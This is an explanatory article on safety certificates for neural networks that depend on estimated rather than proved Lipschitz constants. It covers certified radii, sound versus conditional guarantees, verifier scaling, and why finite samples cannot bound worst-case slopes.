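# Safety Guarantees for Neural Networks That Rest on Estimated Constants

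## What does it mean to build a safety guarantee on an estimated constant?

A safety guarantee for a neural network is a mathematical argument that the network cannot fail within some stated range of conditions, such as an argument that no small change to a photograph will change the label an image classifier gives it. Many of these arguments depend on one number, a limit on how sharply the network's output can change as its input changes. If the number is small enough, the network is safe. For most trained networks nobody has proved what the number is, so engineers run the network on sample inputs, record how sharply the output changes, and infer a value. This estimated constant may be smaller than the true one.

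The demand for such guarantees grew out of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network err. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that these alterations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so ordinary testing can miss them. A network may do well on every test image and still fail on an image almost identical to one of them.

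### Scores, margins and gradients

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. The input is 784 brightness values for a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, and about 150,000 values for a colour photograph at a common research size. A classifier returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

The margin at an input is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. If a network gives "cat" 3.2 and "dog" 2.2, with every other class lower, the margin is 1. The prediction can change only where the margin falls to zero, so a safety guarantee depends on how fast the margin can fall as the input changes. Outside classification, "margin" means any distance between a system and failure, such as the gap between a robot's path and the nearest obstacle.

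The gradient describes that speed at a single point. It is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, and its length (its norm) is the steepest slope in any direction from that point. Finding the gradient takes little computation, but it describes only that point, and a guarantee has to cover a whole region around it.

### From a margin to a certified radius

A Lipschitz constant covers the region. It is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input:

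|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region.

Here g is the margin and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The constant is global if the inequality holds everywhere and local if it holds on a stated region. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states that, for a differentiable function on a region without dents or holes, the smallest valid L equals the largest gradient norm in the region. For example, tanh, an S-shaped function that many networks use internally, is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1, so its global constant is 1. Between 1.5 and 2.5 the curve is nearly flat, and the local constant is about 0.18.

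The basic certificate follows in two steps. Start at an input x where the margin is m. Move a distance r in any direction; by the definition of L, the margin falls by at most L · r, so it is still at least m − L · r. That stays above zero as long as r is less than m/L. Hence the certified radius, the size of change within which the guarantee rules out failure:

r = m / L.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, picture this as a double cone. The margin's graph must stay between two lines with slopes +L and −L that pass through its value at x, and the lower line reaches zero at distance m/L. With many classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii calculated for each rival class. If a local constant is valid only within distance R of x, the certified radius cannot exceed R, even if m/L is larger, because the constant does not bound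 the slope beyond R.

The formula for the radius also depends on which function L describes. Brau and colleagues use the constant for the whole list of scores. Under Euclidean distance, their radius is m/(L√2), because the difference between two scores can change √2 times as fast as the list itself. Using that constant in m/L overstates the radius by 41 per cent.

Suppose the margin is 1 and an engineer estimates L at 4, which gives a certified radius of 0.25. If the true constant is 10, the argument justifies a radius of only 0.1, and the certificate is unsupported between 0.1 and 0.25. If the margin also falls at slope 10 in some direction from x, the prediction flips just past 0.1, inside the region the engineer declared safe. The engineer has then issued a false certificate, which is a statement that a system is safe when it is not.

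In high dimensions, the unsupported shell takes up nearly all of the certified ball's volume. If the certified radius is 0.25 but only a radius of 0.1 is supported, the supported ball fills 16 per cent of the certified ball in two dimensions and about 10⁻³¹² of it in 784. Even so, the failures may occupy only a tiny part of the shell, so random checks inside the certified radius can all pass.

### Using the gradient as well

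The formula m/L is based on the assumption that the worst slope in the region starts right at x, which is too conservative if the gradient at x is known to be small. The alternative is to approximate the margin near x linearly, using its gradient at x, and subtract a bound on the approximation error. This bound, called the remainder term, depends on the curvature M, a Lipschitz constant for the gradient that limits how fast the gradient can change.

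If the gradient norm at x is G, then at distance t from x it is at most G + M · t. Adding up that slope from 0 to r, the margin can fall by at most G · r + M · r²/2. The certified radius is the r at which this uses up the whole margin:

m − G · r − M · r²/2 = 0, so r = (−G + √(G² + 2Mm)) / M.

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) gave an early certificate of this kind, computed by numerical optimization. The closed formula comes from *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024).

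With a margin of 1 and a gradient norm of 2, the certified radius r solves 1 − 2r − M · r²/2 = 0. The radius is about 0.366 for M = 4 and 0.25 for M = 16. An engineer who estimates M at 4 when its true value is 16 therefore certifies a radius of 0.366 when only 0.25 is justified, and the margin at the edge of the certified ball could be as low as −0.80.

This error is milder than the same mistake with L. Raising L fourfold cuts m/L to a quarter. Raising M fourfold here shrinks the radius by about a third, and can never shrink it by more than half, because the gradient term does not depend on M and the remainder grows with the square of the distance.

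*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) orders these bounds by how many derivatives at x they use. The first uses only L and the function's value at x. The second uses the gradient and M, and is tighter than the first at every distance up to 2(L − G)/M. (With L = 4, G = 2 and M = 16, that limit is 0.25, where the two certificates above coincide.) The third also uses the curvature at x, and needs a limit on how fast the curvature changes. Each successive bound uses more information from x, where everything can be computed, but all of them still need a constant that holds across the whole region. The radius is therefore an estimate whenever that constant is.

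### Only one direction of error is dangerous

An estimate of L can be too high or too low. With the same margin of 1 and true constant of 10, the argument supports a radius of 0.1. An estimate of 20 gives a radius of 0.05, which is valid but smaller than necessary. An estimate of 5 gives 0.2, which is twice what the argument supports.

In practice, overestimating the constant does little harm. Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers had given the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid, another S-shaped function common in networks, as 1 instead of 1/4. The resulting certificates were smaller than necessary but still valid. A large enough overestimate, however, makes a certifier useless. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls a certifier vacuous if it certifies no input and sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, so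 a vacuous certifier is still sound.

An estimator that is right on average is not good enough, because it is too low some of the time. A sound certificate needs a sound bound, a value proved to be at least the true constant. Murray makes this point about the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch its input. Power iteration, a standard algorithm, approaches this number from below, so stopping it early gives an unsafe underestimate. Another algorithm, Gram iteration, approaches it from above and gives a cautious answer if stopped early.

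Sampling has the same problem as power iteration. The largest gradient norm among a set of sampled points can never exceed the largest in the region, and Weng and colleagues note that nobody knows how close the two are. They try to correct for this with their CLEVER score, which extrapolates from the sampled maxima.

Overestimating the margin m is dangerous because it makes the radius too large, whereas the dangerous error for L is underestimating it. This is usually a small worry, because running the classifier once gives the margin at x. But the margin can also be a measured quantity. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, applies r = m/L to changes in a network's weights instead of its input. In a test on the language model GPT-2, Scrivens counted the model as safe while its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text,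 stayed below 32.6. The measured perplexity was 16.3, which left a margin of about 16.3. This margin was measured on one held-out set of text and would be somewhat different on another.

A classifier's margin also depends on the arithmetic used to compute it. Murray took a digit classifier, added a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancelled the effect at the output. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it leaves large rounding errors in the scores in the 32-bit arithmetic that deployed networks use. A formally verified certifier that works in exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a second image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The Lipschitz constants were correct, and the failures came from rounding. The same search found no such pair on ordinarily trained networks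 at the usual distances, so this is mainly a danger where someone can tamper with the weights.

### Sound, statistical and conditional guarantees

People use the word "guarantee" for three statements that differ a great deal:

- Sound: no input in this region fails.
- Statistical: at most a share ε of the sampling distribution fails, with confidence 1 − β.
- Conditional: if the estimated constant is at least as large as the true one, no input in this region fails.

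The sound statement involves no probability. It needs a proved constant, and it covers every input in the region, including one that an attacker picks. It establishes stability but not correctness. As Brau and colleagues put it, a model that is confidently wrong at x is then certain to stay confidently wrong nearby.

The statistical statement involves two probabilities. The tester draws test inputs from a probability distribution called the sampling distribution, and the violation probability ε is the share of that distribution on which the property fails. The confidence 1 − β is the probability, over the random draw of the sample, that the reported bound on ε is correct. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs independently and none fails. If more than 1 per cent of the distribution failed, this result would have a probability below 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. So the tester can report a violation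 probability of at most 1 per cent with confidence above 99.99 per cent. Up to 1 per cent of inputs may still fail, since the 99.99 per cent is the confidence in the bound, not the share of inputs that are safe.

In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) describe the same two nested layers in scenario optimization, which fits a design to randomly sampled constraints and then bounds how often the design violates unseen ones. They warn that the inner layer allows rare but critical violations, and that no finite sample can bring ε to zero with this method.

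Samari and colleagues show how a Lipschitz constant L removes ε. The system is tested on a grid, with every point of the region within distance ρ of some grid point. If the margin at each grid point is greater than L · ρ, the certified balls around the grid points cover the region and nothing in it fails. With margins of at least 1 and L = 4, a grid with ρ just under 0.25 is enough. But if L is really 10, a margin of 1 certifies a ball of radius only 0.1, and balls of that size leave gaps. The theorem takes L as given, so when L is estimated, the conclusion depends on the estimate not being too low.

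The conditional guarantee does not include the probability that its premise, the estimated constant, is valid, and often nobody has quantified that probability. Some estimators do come with a confidence level. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) considers replacing proved sensitivity constants with the steepest slopes seen in data, and subtracts the estimator's chance of error from the overall confidence, so a 95 per cent guarantee with an estimator that fails 1 per cent of the time becomes a 94 per cent guarantee. That figure relies on assumptions about how densely the data cover the region. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), on the stability of interconnected systems, proves that its estimate reaches the true constant only in the limit of unlimited data.

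Scrivens's results include an example of each kind. The GPT-2 test yields only the conditional and statistical ones. Scrivens estimated L in that test from trial changes to the weights and applied a safety factor of five, so the reported result of zero unsafe changes within the certified radius is "conditional" on that value being a valid upper bound. Scrivens also tried 50 weight changes inside the radius, and all were safe. If these were independent random draws, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 6 per cent of changes drawn this way are unsafe. Scrivens derives L analytically and calls the result unconditional only for systems with at most 17,408 adjustable weights, compared with 147,456 in the GPT-2 test.

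Scrivens reasonably argues that the condition is a "falsifiable engineering claim" that better estimation strengthens. However, no number of pairs of points with slopes below the estimate can prove the condition, though one pair with a slope above it is enough to refute it.

The usual labels, "probabilistic" and "deterministic", don't distinguish a guarantee built on a known constant from one built on an estimate. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), the companion paper to Scrivens's, contrasts the "probabilistic" safety of rival methods with the "deterministic" safety of a Lipschitz ball. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a known Lipschitz constant, and defends the assumption on the ground that many methods can estimate one from data. In both papers, the step from the constant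 to the conclusion is deterministic. But when the constant is estimated from data, "deterministic" describes only that step, and the guarantee as a whole is conditional on the estimate being valid.

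## Why are the constants estimated instead of proved?

Anyone with a network's weights can prove an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant in seconds, without running the network. This quick bound is usually so far above the true constant that it certifies almost nothing. Tighter bounds take much more computation, and the amount grows quickly with the size of the network.

### Multiplying the layers

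A network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds fixed offsets, and applies a simple activation function to each result, which gives the output of one neuron. The most common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The quick bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. Luo and colleagues prove in their survey that when one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. A weight matrix's constant is its spectral norm and ReLU's constant is 1, so the quick bound is sound for the whole network.

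A network with two neurons shows how this overshoots:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x| with weights 1 and −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product is too large because it allows for both neurons responding at once, while in this network one is always off when the other is on. The error compounds with depth. Ten copies of this network in a row still compute |x|, so the true constant is still 1, but the product is 1,024.

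*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) reports a product of about 3 × 10¹⁰ for a test network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. With a margin of 1, this product certifies a radius of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

### Semidefinite bounds

A better bound has to use what the activation functions can and cannot do. Take the two-neuron network again. Suppose the input changes by d, and the two neurons' outputs change by a and b. ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so a lies between 0 and d, which means that a(d − a) is never negative. The second neuron receives −x, so b lies between 0 and −d, and b(−d − b) is never negative either. Now write

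d² − (a + b)² = (d − a + b)² + 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b).

No term on the right can be negative, so the output change a + b is never larger than the input change d. This proves an exact constant of 1.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, a method that searches for proofs of this kind automatically. It gives each neuron a multiplier (both are 2 in the example) and looks for the smallest L for which the leftover term can never be negative. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem with reliable algorithms that require a lot of computation. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 12 minutes with 3,000. It also took about 12 minutes on a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons, but only because Fazlyab and colleagues split the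 network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' constants, which can bring back some of the overshoot.

They also proposed a version with an extra constraint for every pair of neurons, and described it as the most accurate. This version is unsound because it wrongly assumes that the difference between two neurons obeys the same slope limits as a single neuron. If one neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −2 to 0, their ReLU outputs rise by 1 and 0. The difference in input changes is −1 and the difference in output changes is +1, which gives a slope of −1, but the constraint allows only slopes from 0 to 1. A bound that relies on this constraint is therefore unproved and may be too low. The versions with one multiplier per neuron or per layer do not use this constraint.

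Later work has mostly tried to make the method faster and more widely applicable. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, extended it to convolutional networks, the standard design for images, but called scaling it to deep state-of-the-art networks an open problem. Xu and Sivaranjani replaced the one large program with a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the running time grows in proportion to depth. They tested networks of up to 70 layers of 120 neurons, with an hour allowed per bound. A variant that uses a formula at each layer finishes almost instantly but gives looser bounds.

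Their larger gain comes from bounding the slope only within a ball around one input. In a small ball, many neurons cannot switch between on and off. A neuron that stays on has a slope of exactly 1, and one that stays off has a slope of 0, so the algorithm can replace the general range of 0 to 1 with a much narrower one. It computes these ranges layer by layer, using each layer's bound to limit the next layer's inputs. On one network of 60 layers, the local bound was more than a billion times smaller than LipSDP's global one. The comparison favors the new algorithm, because a global bound has to cover every input and the test network happened to be nearly flat in the chosen ball.

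The gain was smaller on a trained network. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to have small gradients, the average certified radius was 6.1 times the one from the layer product. For a digit with a margin of 10, the network's layer product of 236 certifies a Euclidean radius of 0.03, about the same as changing one pixel by 3 per cent of its range, and a radius six times as large is still less than 0.2.

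### What NP-hardness rules out

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many puzzles and scheduling problems that have no known fast algorithm. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off neurons, each with its own slope, and the constant is the largest slope among the patterns that some input produces.

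A small neural network can encode a hard logic problem, as one test set in the annual competition for neural network verifiers shows. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each network in the set encodes a logic formula with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Some input meets the conditions on the network's outputs exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also quickly decide whether any such formula can be solved.

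Unless P = NP, the hardness result rules out a method that is exact and fast on every network. It still allows sound upper bounds, such as the layer product, and bounds that are close to exact on many networks. Exact computation is also possible on small networks, and Jordan and Dimakis did it with mixed-integer programming. The hardness result concerns the worst network, which may be much harder than the ones people train.

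Sampling does not avoid this difficulty, because a sampler that quickly found the steepest slope of every network would be solving the same hard problems. Even Virmaux and Scaman's practical algorithm resorts to a greedy search, and Fazlyab and colleagues warn that its result may be below the true constant.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

A verifier can work without the constant. It takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and tries either to prove that the property holds throughout the region or to find an input that violates it. The best tools first compute bounds on the outputs over the region. If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem, for example into one case where a neuron is on and another where it is off, and tries again on each.

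In the 2026 competition the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them with proofs and the rest with counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The networks varied greatly in size:

| Network | Weights | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a photo classifier from 2014 | 138 million | up to 150,528 |
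| Image generators with a built-in checker | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| Classifiers for small photos in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel, and the image generators have only five inputs to search over. Entrants also only had to attempt networks of these sizes, and even the winner left 209 problems unsolved.

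In the sentence classifiers, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network sorts those lists into two classes. The verifier checks only the small network, so the proof does not cover the language model.

Some entrants themselves turned to sampling. NNV's developers, who came fifth, added a statistical method for larger networks, which they say gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox reports that a property holds when a search over sampled points finds no violation, and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

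### Why transformers are harder

GPT-2, which is small by today's standards, has more than a thousand times as many weights as the vision transformers in the table. Current language models are built on transformers, whose central operation, self-attention, is a problem for any method that multiplies constants together.

Self-attention takes a list of tokens, which are pieces of text or image represented as numbers, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products between tokens, so changing a token changes both the values being averaged and their weights. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that standard dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

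A case with three tokens shows why. Let each token be a single number, with values 0, s and −s, and weight each token by the exponential of its product with the token being replaced. For the first token all the products are zero, so the three weights are equal and the output is 0. If the first token now moves slightly towards s, the weights shift towards s and away from −s. The slope of the output at that point works out as

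(2s² + 1) / 3.

This is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10 and 6,667 when s = 100. No number L is large enough for every s, so the layer product cannot be computed.

On a bounded region the slope is bounded, so a local constant does exist. Most transformers also keep their tokens in a bounded region by rescaling them before each attention layer, a step called layer normalization. But layer normalization divides by the spread of the numbers in a token, which can be close to zero. Even with the usual safeguard of adding 10⁻⁵ under the square root, its slope can reach about 316. Multiplying such worst cases over dozens of layers gives an enormous bound. The competition's vision transformers use batch normalization instead, which is a fixed rescaling once training is over. Their designers also kept them to two or three layers and allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range. The two networks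 classify about 60 per cent of small photos correctly.

### Networks built with a known constant

A designer can fix the constant before training instead of measuring it afterwards. The simplest way is to force every weight matrix to have a spectral norm of at most 1, so that the product of the layers' norms is also at most 1.

Dividing every score by 100 is an easy way to divide L by 100, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor and leaves the certified radius unchanged. It is difficult to get large margins while keeping L small, and limiting each layer's norm to 1 makes this harder than it needs to be. The network for |x| has a true constant of 1, but it is not allowed under this limit because each of its layers has norm √2. The steepest V shape that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can produce under the limit has slopes of 1/2. A classifier that needed the full slope would have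 half the margin and half the certified radius.

*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that describing all the networks with a given constant is itself NP-hard, so every practical design leaves some out. Its design for convolutional networks leaves out fewer because it uses conditions like those in LipSDP instead of norm limits. After training, the network runs as an ordinary convolutional network, with no extra computation.

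Networks trained to be provably robust can be much less accurate, as results from a related approach called certified training show. This approach rewards a network during training for having provable margins but does not fix its constant. Ordinary networks correctly classify more than 95 per cent of the photos in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. A certified network trained for pixel changes of 2/255 classified 83.5 per cent correctly and was provably robust on 66.0 per cent. For changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Even with networks trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 per cent of test images after 1,000 seconds each.

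A designer has this option only before training. For an existing network, the choice is between a proved bound and a sampled one, and the two can differ by many orders of magnitude. At the centre of the region that Xu and Sivaranjani tested, their 30-layer network has a slope of only 0.0015. Using that slope as the constant would certify a radius of 667 for a margin of 1, compared with 3 × 10⁻¹¹ from the layer product. Their best local bound, which holds only inside a given ball, falls sharply once the ball's radius is down to 1/25 and approaches the measured slope in even smaller balls. For a wider region, or a network too large for these methods, the engineer can use a proved constant that certifies almost nothing or a sampled one that may be too small.

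## Can a finite sample bound the worst case?

Taking more samples improves the estimate of a constant, but no finite number of samples can prove that the estimate is high enough. Any finite set of sample points leaves gaps, and a function can behave in any way inside them without changing the sampled values.

### A spike between the samples

Suppose an engineer samples a function at 10,000 points between 0 and 1 and gets the value 0 every time. The function could be 0 everywhere, with a Lipschitz constant of 0, or it could have a narrow spike between two of the sample points. A triangular spike of height h and width w has a slope of 2h/w, so a spike of height 1 that covers one millionth of the interval has a slope of 2 million. Making the spike narrower or taller raises the slope without limit.

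The probability that 10,000 uniform random samples would all miss this spike is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. About 3 million samples would give a 95 per cent chance of hitting it, but the same number would miss a spike a thousand times narrower 99.7 per cent of the time. Measuring gradients instead of values makes no difference, because the gradient is also 0 everywhere outside the spike.

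A finite sample gives a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If two sampled points lie 0.5 apart and the network's outputs at those points differ by 2, the constant is at least 4.

A small network can produce the spike exactly, with three ReLU neurons:

f(x) = s · [ReLU(x − a) − 2 · ReLU(x − a − w/2) + ReLU(x − a − w)].

Here a is the point where the spike starts and s is its slope. A weight of 2 million would look suspicious, but a network can reach the same slope by doubling a signal in each of 21 layers, with no weight above 2. (Ian Goodfellow's staircase counterexample to the CLEVER score relies on the same weakness of sampling.) An engineer with the weights can use the layer product to cap the slope, but that calculation doesn't use the samples.

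Choosing the sample points cleverly does not help either. In *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, Malherbe and Vayatis (2017) studied algorithms that search for a function's maximum one evaluation at a time, including those that use earlier results to pick the next point. They proved that for any such algorithm, any number of evaluations and any shortfall C, there is a function with a finite Lipschitz constant on which the algorithm misses the maximum by at least C, with probability as close to 1 as one likes. Searching for the largest gradient norm runs into the same problem.

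A safety guarantee has to cover exceptional points, so narrow spikes matter even if they are rare. Malherbe and Vayatis, however, write that the spikes in a related proof "do not present a large interest from a practical perspective". *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make the constant arbitrarily large while the function is nearly constant elsewhere, and proposes an average slope as a better measure. An average slope makes sense for predicting average error, but it can miss a narrow spike. Such spikes may well be rare in ordinarily trained networks, but that would be a fact about training, which nobody can establish from the samples alone, and it would not cover a network with a planted backdoor.

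### What samples do establish

Random samples can bound the fraction of a region where the gradient norm exceeds a given value, but they can't bound the maximum norm. If 10,000 random points show no gradient norm above 4, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the norm exceeds 4 in at most 0.03 per cent of the region.

In *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020) estimate the Lipschitz constant by taking the steepest slope between noisy observations and subtracting an allowance for noise. They call the result "guaranteed to be close to the true Lipschitz constant" with high probability, given enough data. But the learning theorem they cite only limits the share of the distribution that lies above the fitted line, whose slope is the estimate. If the function has a narrow spike, that share can be tiny while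 the true constant is thousands of times the estimate. For any fixed function, the estimate converges to the true constant as data accumulates, but the amount of data needed depends on the function.

Keslin (2026) states in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant without sampling every point, but that a lower confidence bound is feasible. Keslin considers noisy simulations, run several times at each sampled setting. For each candidate constant, a statistical test checks whether any function with that constant comes close enough to the average results. The lower bound is the smallest candidate the test does not reject, and the true constant is at least that large with confidence 1 − α. As the number of sampled settings grows, the probability of rejecting any given candidate below the true constant approaches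 1, so the bound's shortfall shrinks to zero.

Despite the title, Keslin's proof concerns a lower bound. Keslin suggests that a large α can turn it into an upper bound "in some sense". A larger α raises the estimate because the candidate function must follow the noisy averages more closely, which makes it steeper. But the extra steepness comes from noise at the sampled settings, not from how the underlying function behaves between them.

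### Two robots with identical data

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the spike argument into a theorem about robots. The designers have a simulator and a few isolated measurements from the real machine. Each measurement records a state, a control input and the state that followed, and the model error is the gap between the real and simulated next states. A plan is a fixed sequence of control inputs. Before the robot carries it out, a certifier calculates a tube, a set of possible states for each time step, and certifies the plan if the tube avoids every obstacle.

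The proof constructs two robots from a model error that fits all the measurements. It follows the plan to a state with no measurement nearby. Around that state, it adds a smooth bump of height a to one robot's model error and subtracts the same bump from the other's. The bump is zero at every measurement, so the two robots produce identical data, and a deterministic certifier must give the same answer for both. But their next states are 2a apart, so a tube that is valid for both must be at least 2a wide. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no finite width is enough.

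Huang and colleagues call the result a trilemma. When a plan enters an unmeasured region, no deterministic certifier can simultaneously be sound for every robot that fits the data, return a tube of finite width, and make no assumption about the model error away from the data. A certifier that gives up soundness can return narrow tubes, but they may be wrong. Giving up finite width means in practice declining the plan. Keeping both requires an assumption about the model error away from the data. Adding randomness does not distinguish two robots that produce identical data, because the certifier gives each answer with the same probability for both.

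A smoothness assumption limits the bump's height but does not rule the bump out. If the slope is bounded, the tallest bump that fits into a gap of radius h has height proportional to h, and if the curvature is bounded, the height is proportional to h². Every sound tube therefore still has a minimum width, which depends on how much the robot's later motion amplifies a small difference.

The experiments include a baseline that gives up soundness by taking one error bound from all the measurements and applying it everywhere. On a simulated point mass, it certified every plan that entered an unmeasured region. None of its tubes contained the true path, and half of the certified plans were unsafe. On a simulated car, raising the number of measurements from 25 to 400 reduced the share of true paths inside its tubes from 42 to 4.5 per cent. The extra measurements came from a corridor the car was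 not heading for, so they narrowed the tube without adding any information about the car's route.

ForeReach, the method Huang and colleagues propose, assumes a Lipschitz bound on the model error, which the user has to declare and justify by other means. When the declared bounds were valid, ForeReach certified none of the plans that entered unmeasured regions. With 400 measurements, it certified 98 per cent of the car's safe plans in the well-measured corridor.

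ForeReach also checks the declared bound against the data. If any two measurements differ by more than the bound and the measurement noise allow, it does not certify the plan. To test this check, Huang and colleagues declared a bound far too low. The model error in this test was flat at the speeds where all the measurements lay and rose at higher speeds. The error's empirical constant over the tested region was about 31.7 times the declared bound. No pair of measurements contradicted the bound, so the check passed, and ForeReach certified a plan that ran into the obstacle.

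With noisy measurements the check passed again, but this time the allowance for noise widened the tube so much that ForeReach declined the plan anyway. The check began to reject the declared value only after Huang and colleagues halved it, and then in only 9 of 140 conditions. The steep part covered a whole range of speeds, not just a narrow spike, and the measurements missed it because they stopped short of that range.

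### Assumptions that restore an upper bound

*Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) calls a guaranteed upper bound "intractable" without further assumptions, such as limits on higher derivatives or conditions on the sampling, and approximates its constant from data. Each assumption that would guarantee an upper bound has a drawback.

**A known constant and a fine grid.** The grid argument of Samari and colleagues needs a tested point within distance ρ of every input, and a margin above L · ρ at each tested point. The smallest number of points that achieves this is the region's covering number. A simple way to cover a cube with sides of length 1 is to split it into cells with sides of 0.1 and test the centre of each cell:

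| Inputs | Grid points | Greatest distance to a grid point | Margin needed if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 1 billion | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 3,072 | 10³⁰⁷² | 2.8 | 11 |

The last row corresponds to a small colour photograph. Its grid has too many points to sample and is still coarse, because the distance from a cell's centre to its corner grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Any set of points that comes within 0.25 of every such photograph must contain at least 10⁵³¹⁵ points, since the balls of radius 0.25 around them have to cover the whole cube.

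Malherbe and Vayatis give the matching rate for finding a maximum when the constant is known. With n evaluations in d dimensions, the best possible algorithm's worst-case error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving the error takes 4 times as many evaluations in two dimensions and 512 times as many in nine.

Easy parts of the region need fewer points. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz showed in 2021 that the number of evaluations needed to find a maximum of f and certify it to within ε is nearly proportional to

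∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)ᵈ.

Where f is far below its maximum, one evaluation rules out a large ball, so that part of the region needs few evaluations. In nine dimensions with ε = 0.1, an area where f equals its maximum needs more than 2 billion times as many evaluations as an area of the same size where f is lower by 1. In a safety problem, the areas that need the most evaluations for their size are therefore those where the margin is close to its minimum. Some functions need many evaluations everywhere. *Mini-Minimax Uncertainty Quantification for Emulators* (2013) starts from the smallest constant consistent with the data, the most optimistic choice, and constructs functions that would still take a large number of further observations to determine accurately.

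A finite sample can bound the Lipschitz constant L if a limit M on the curvature is known. When every point lies within ρ of a sample, L is at most the largest sampled gradient norm plus M · ρ. For example, a largest sampled norm of 4 with M = 16 and ρ = 0.05 proves that L is at most 4.8. Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu (2011) use the same idea in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant*. They divide the region into bins, estimate average slopes from the differences between neighbouring bins, and use a limit on second derivatives to bound how far the true constant can exceed those averages.

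This method still needs a grid, and it replaces the unknown L with an unknown M, which samples also cannot bound. It generally fails for ReLU networks because their gradient jumps where a neuron switches on, so no finite M exists.

If the gradient norm is near its maximum on at least a share γ of the region, then n uniform random samples all miss that part with probability at most (1 − γ)ⁿ. For γ = 1 per cent, 459 samples give 99 per cent confidence of hitting it. For γ = one millionth, the same confidence requires 4.6 million.

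This formula does not include the number of inputs, which makes the assumption look less demanding than it is. Suppose the steepest gradient norm is 10 and M is 16. The norm is then at least 5 throughout a ball of radius 0.31 around the steepest point, and the curvature limit guarantees no other steep region. If the ball lies wholly inside the unit cube, it fills 62 per cent of the cube in one dimension, about one part in 11,000 in nine dimensions, and a fraction of 10⁻⁵⁰¹⁷ in 3,072 dimensions.

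### How many samples does an accurate estimate take?

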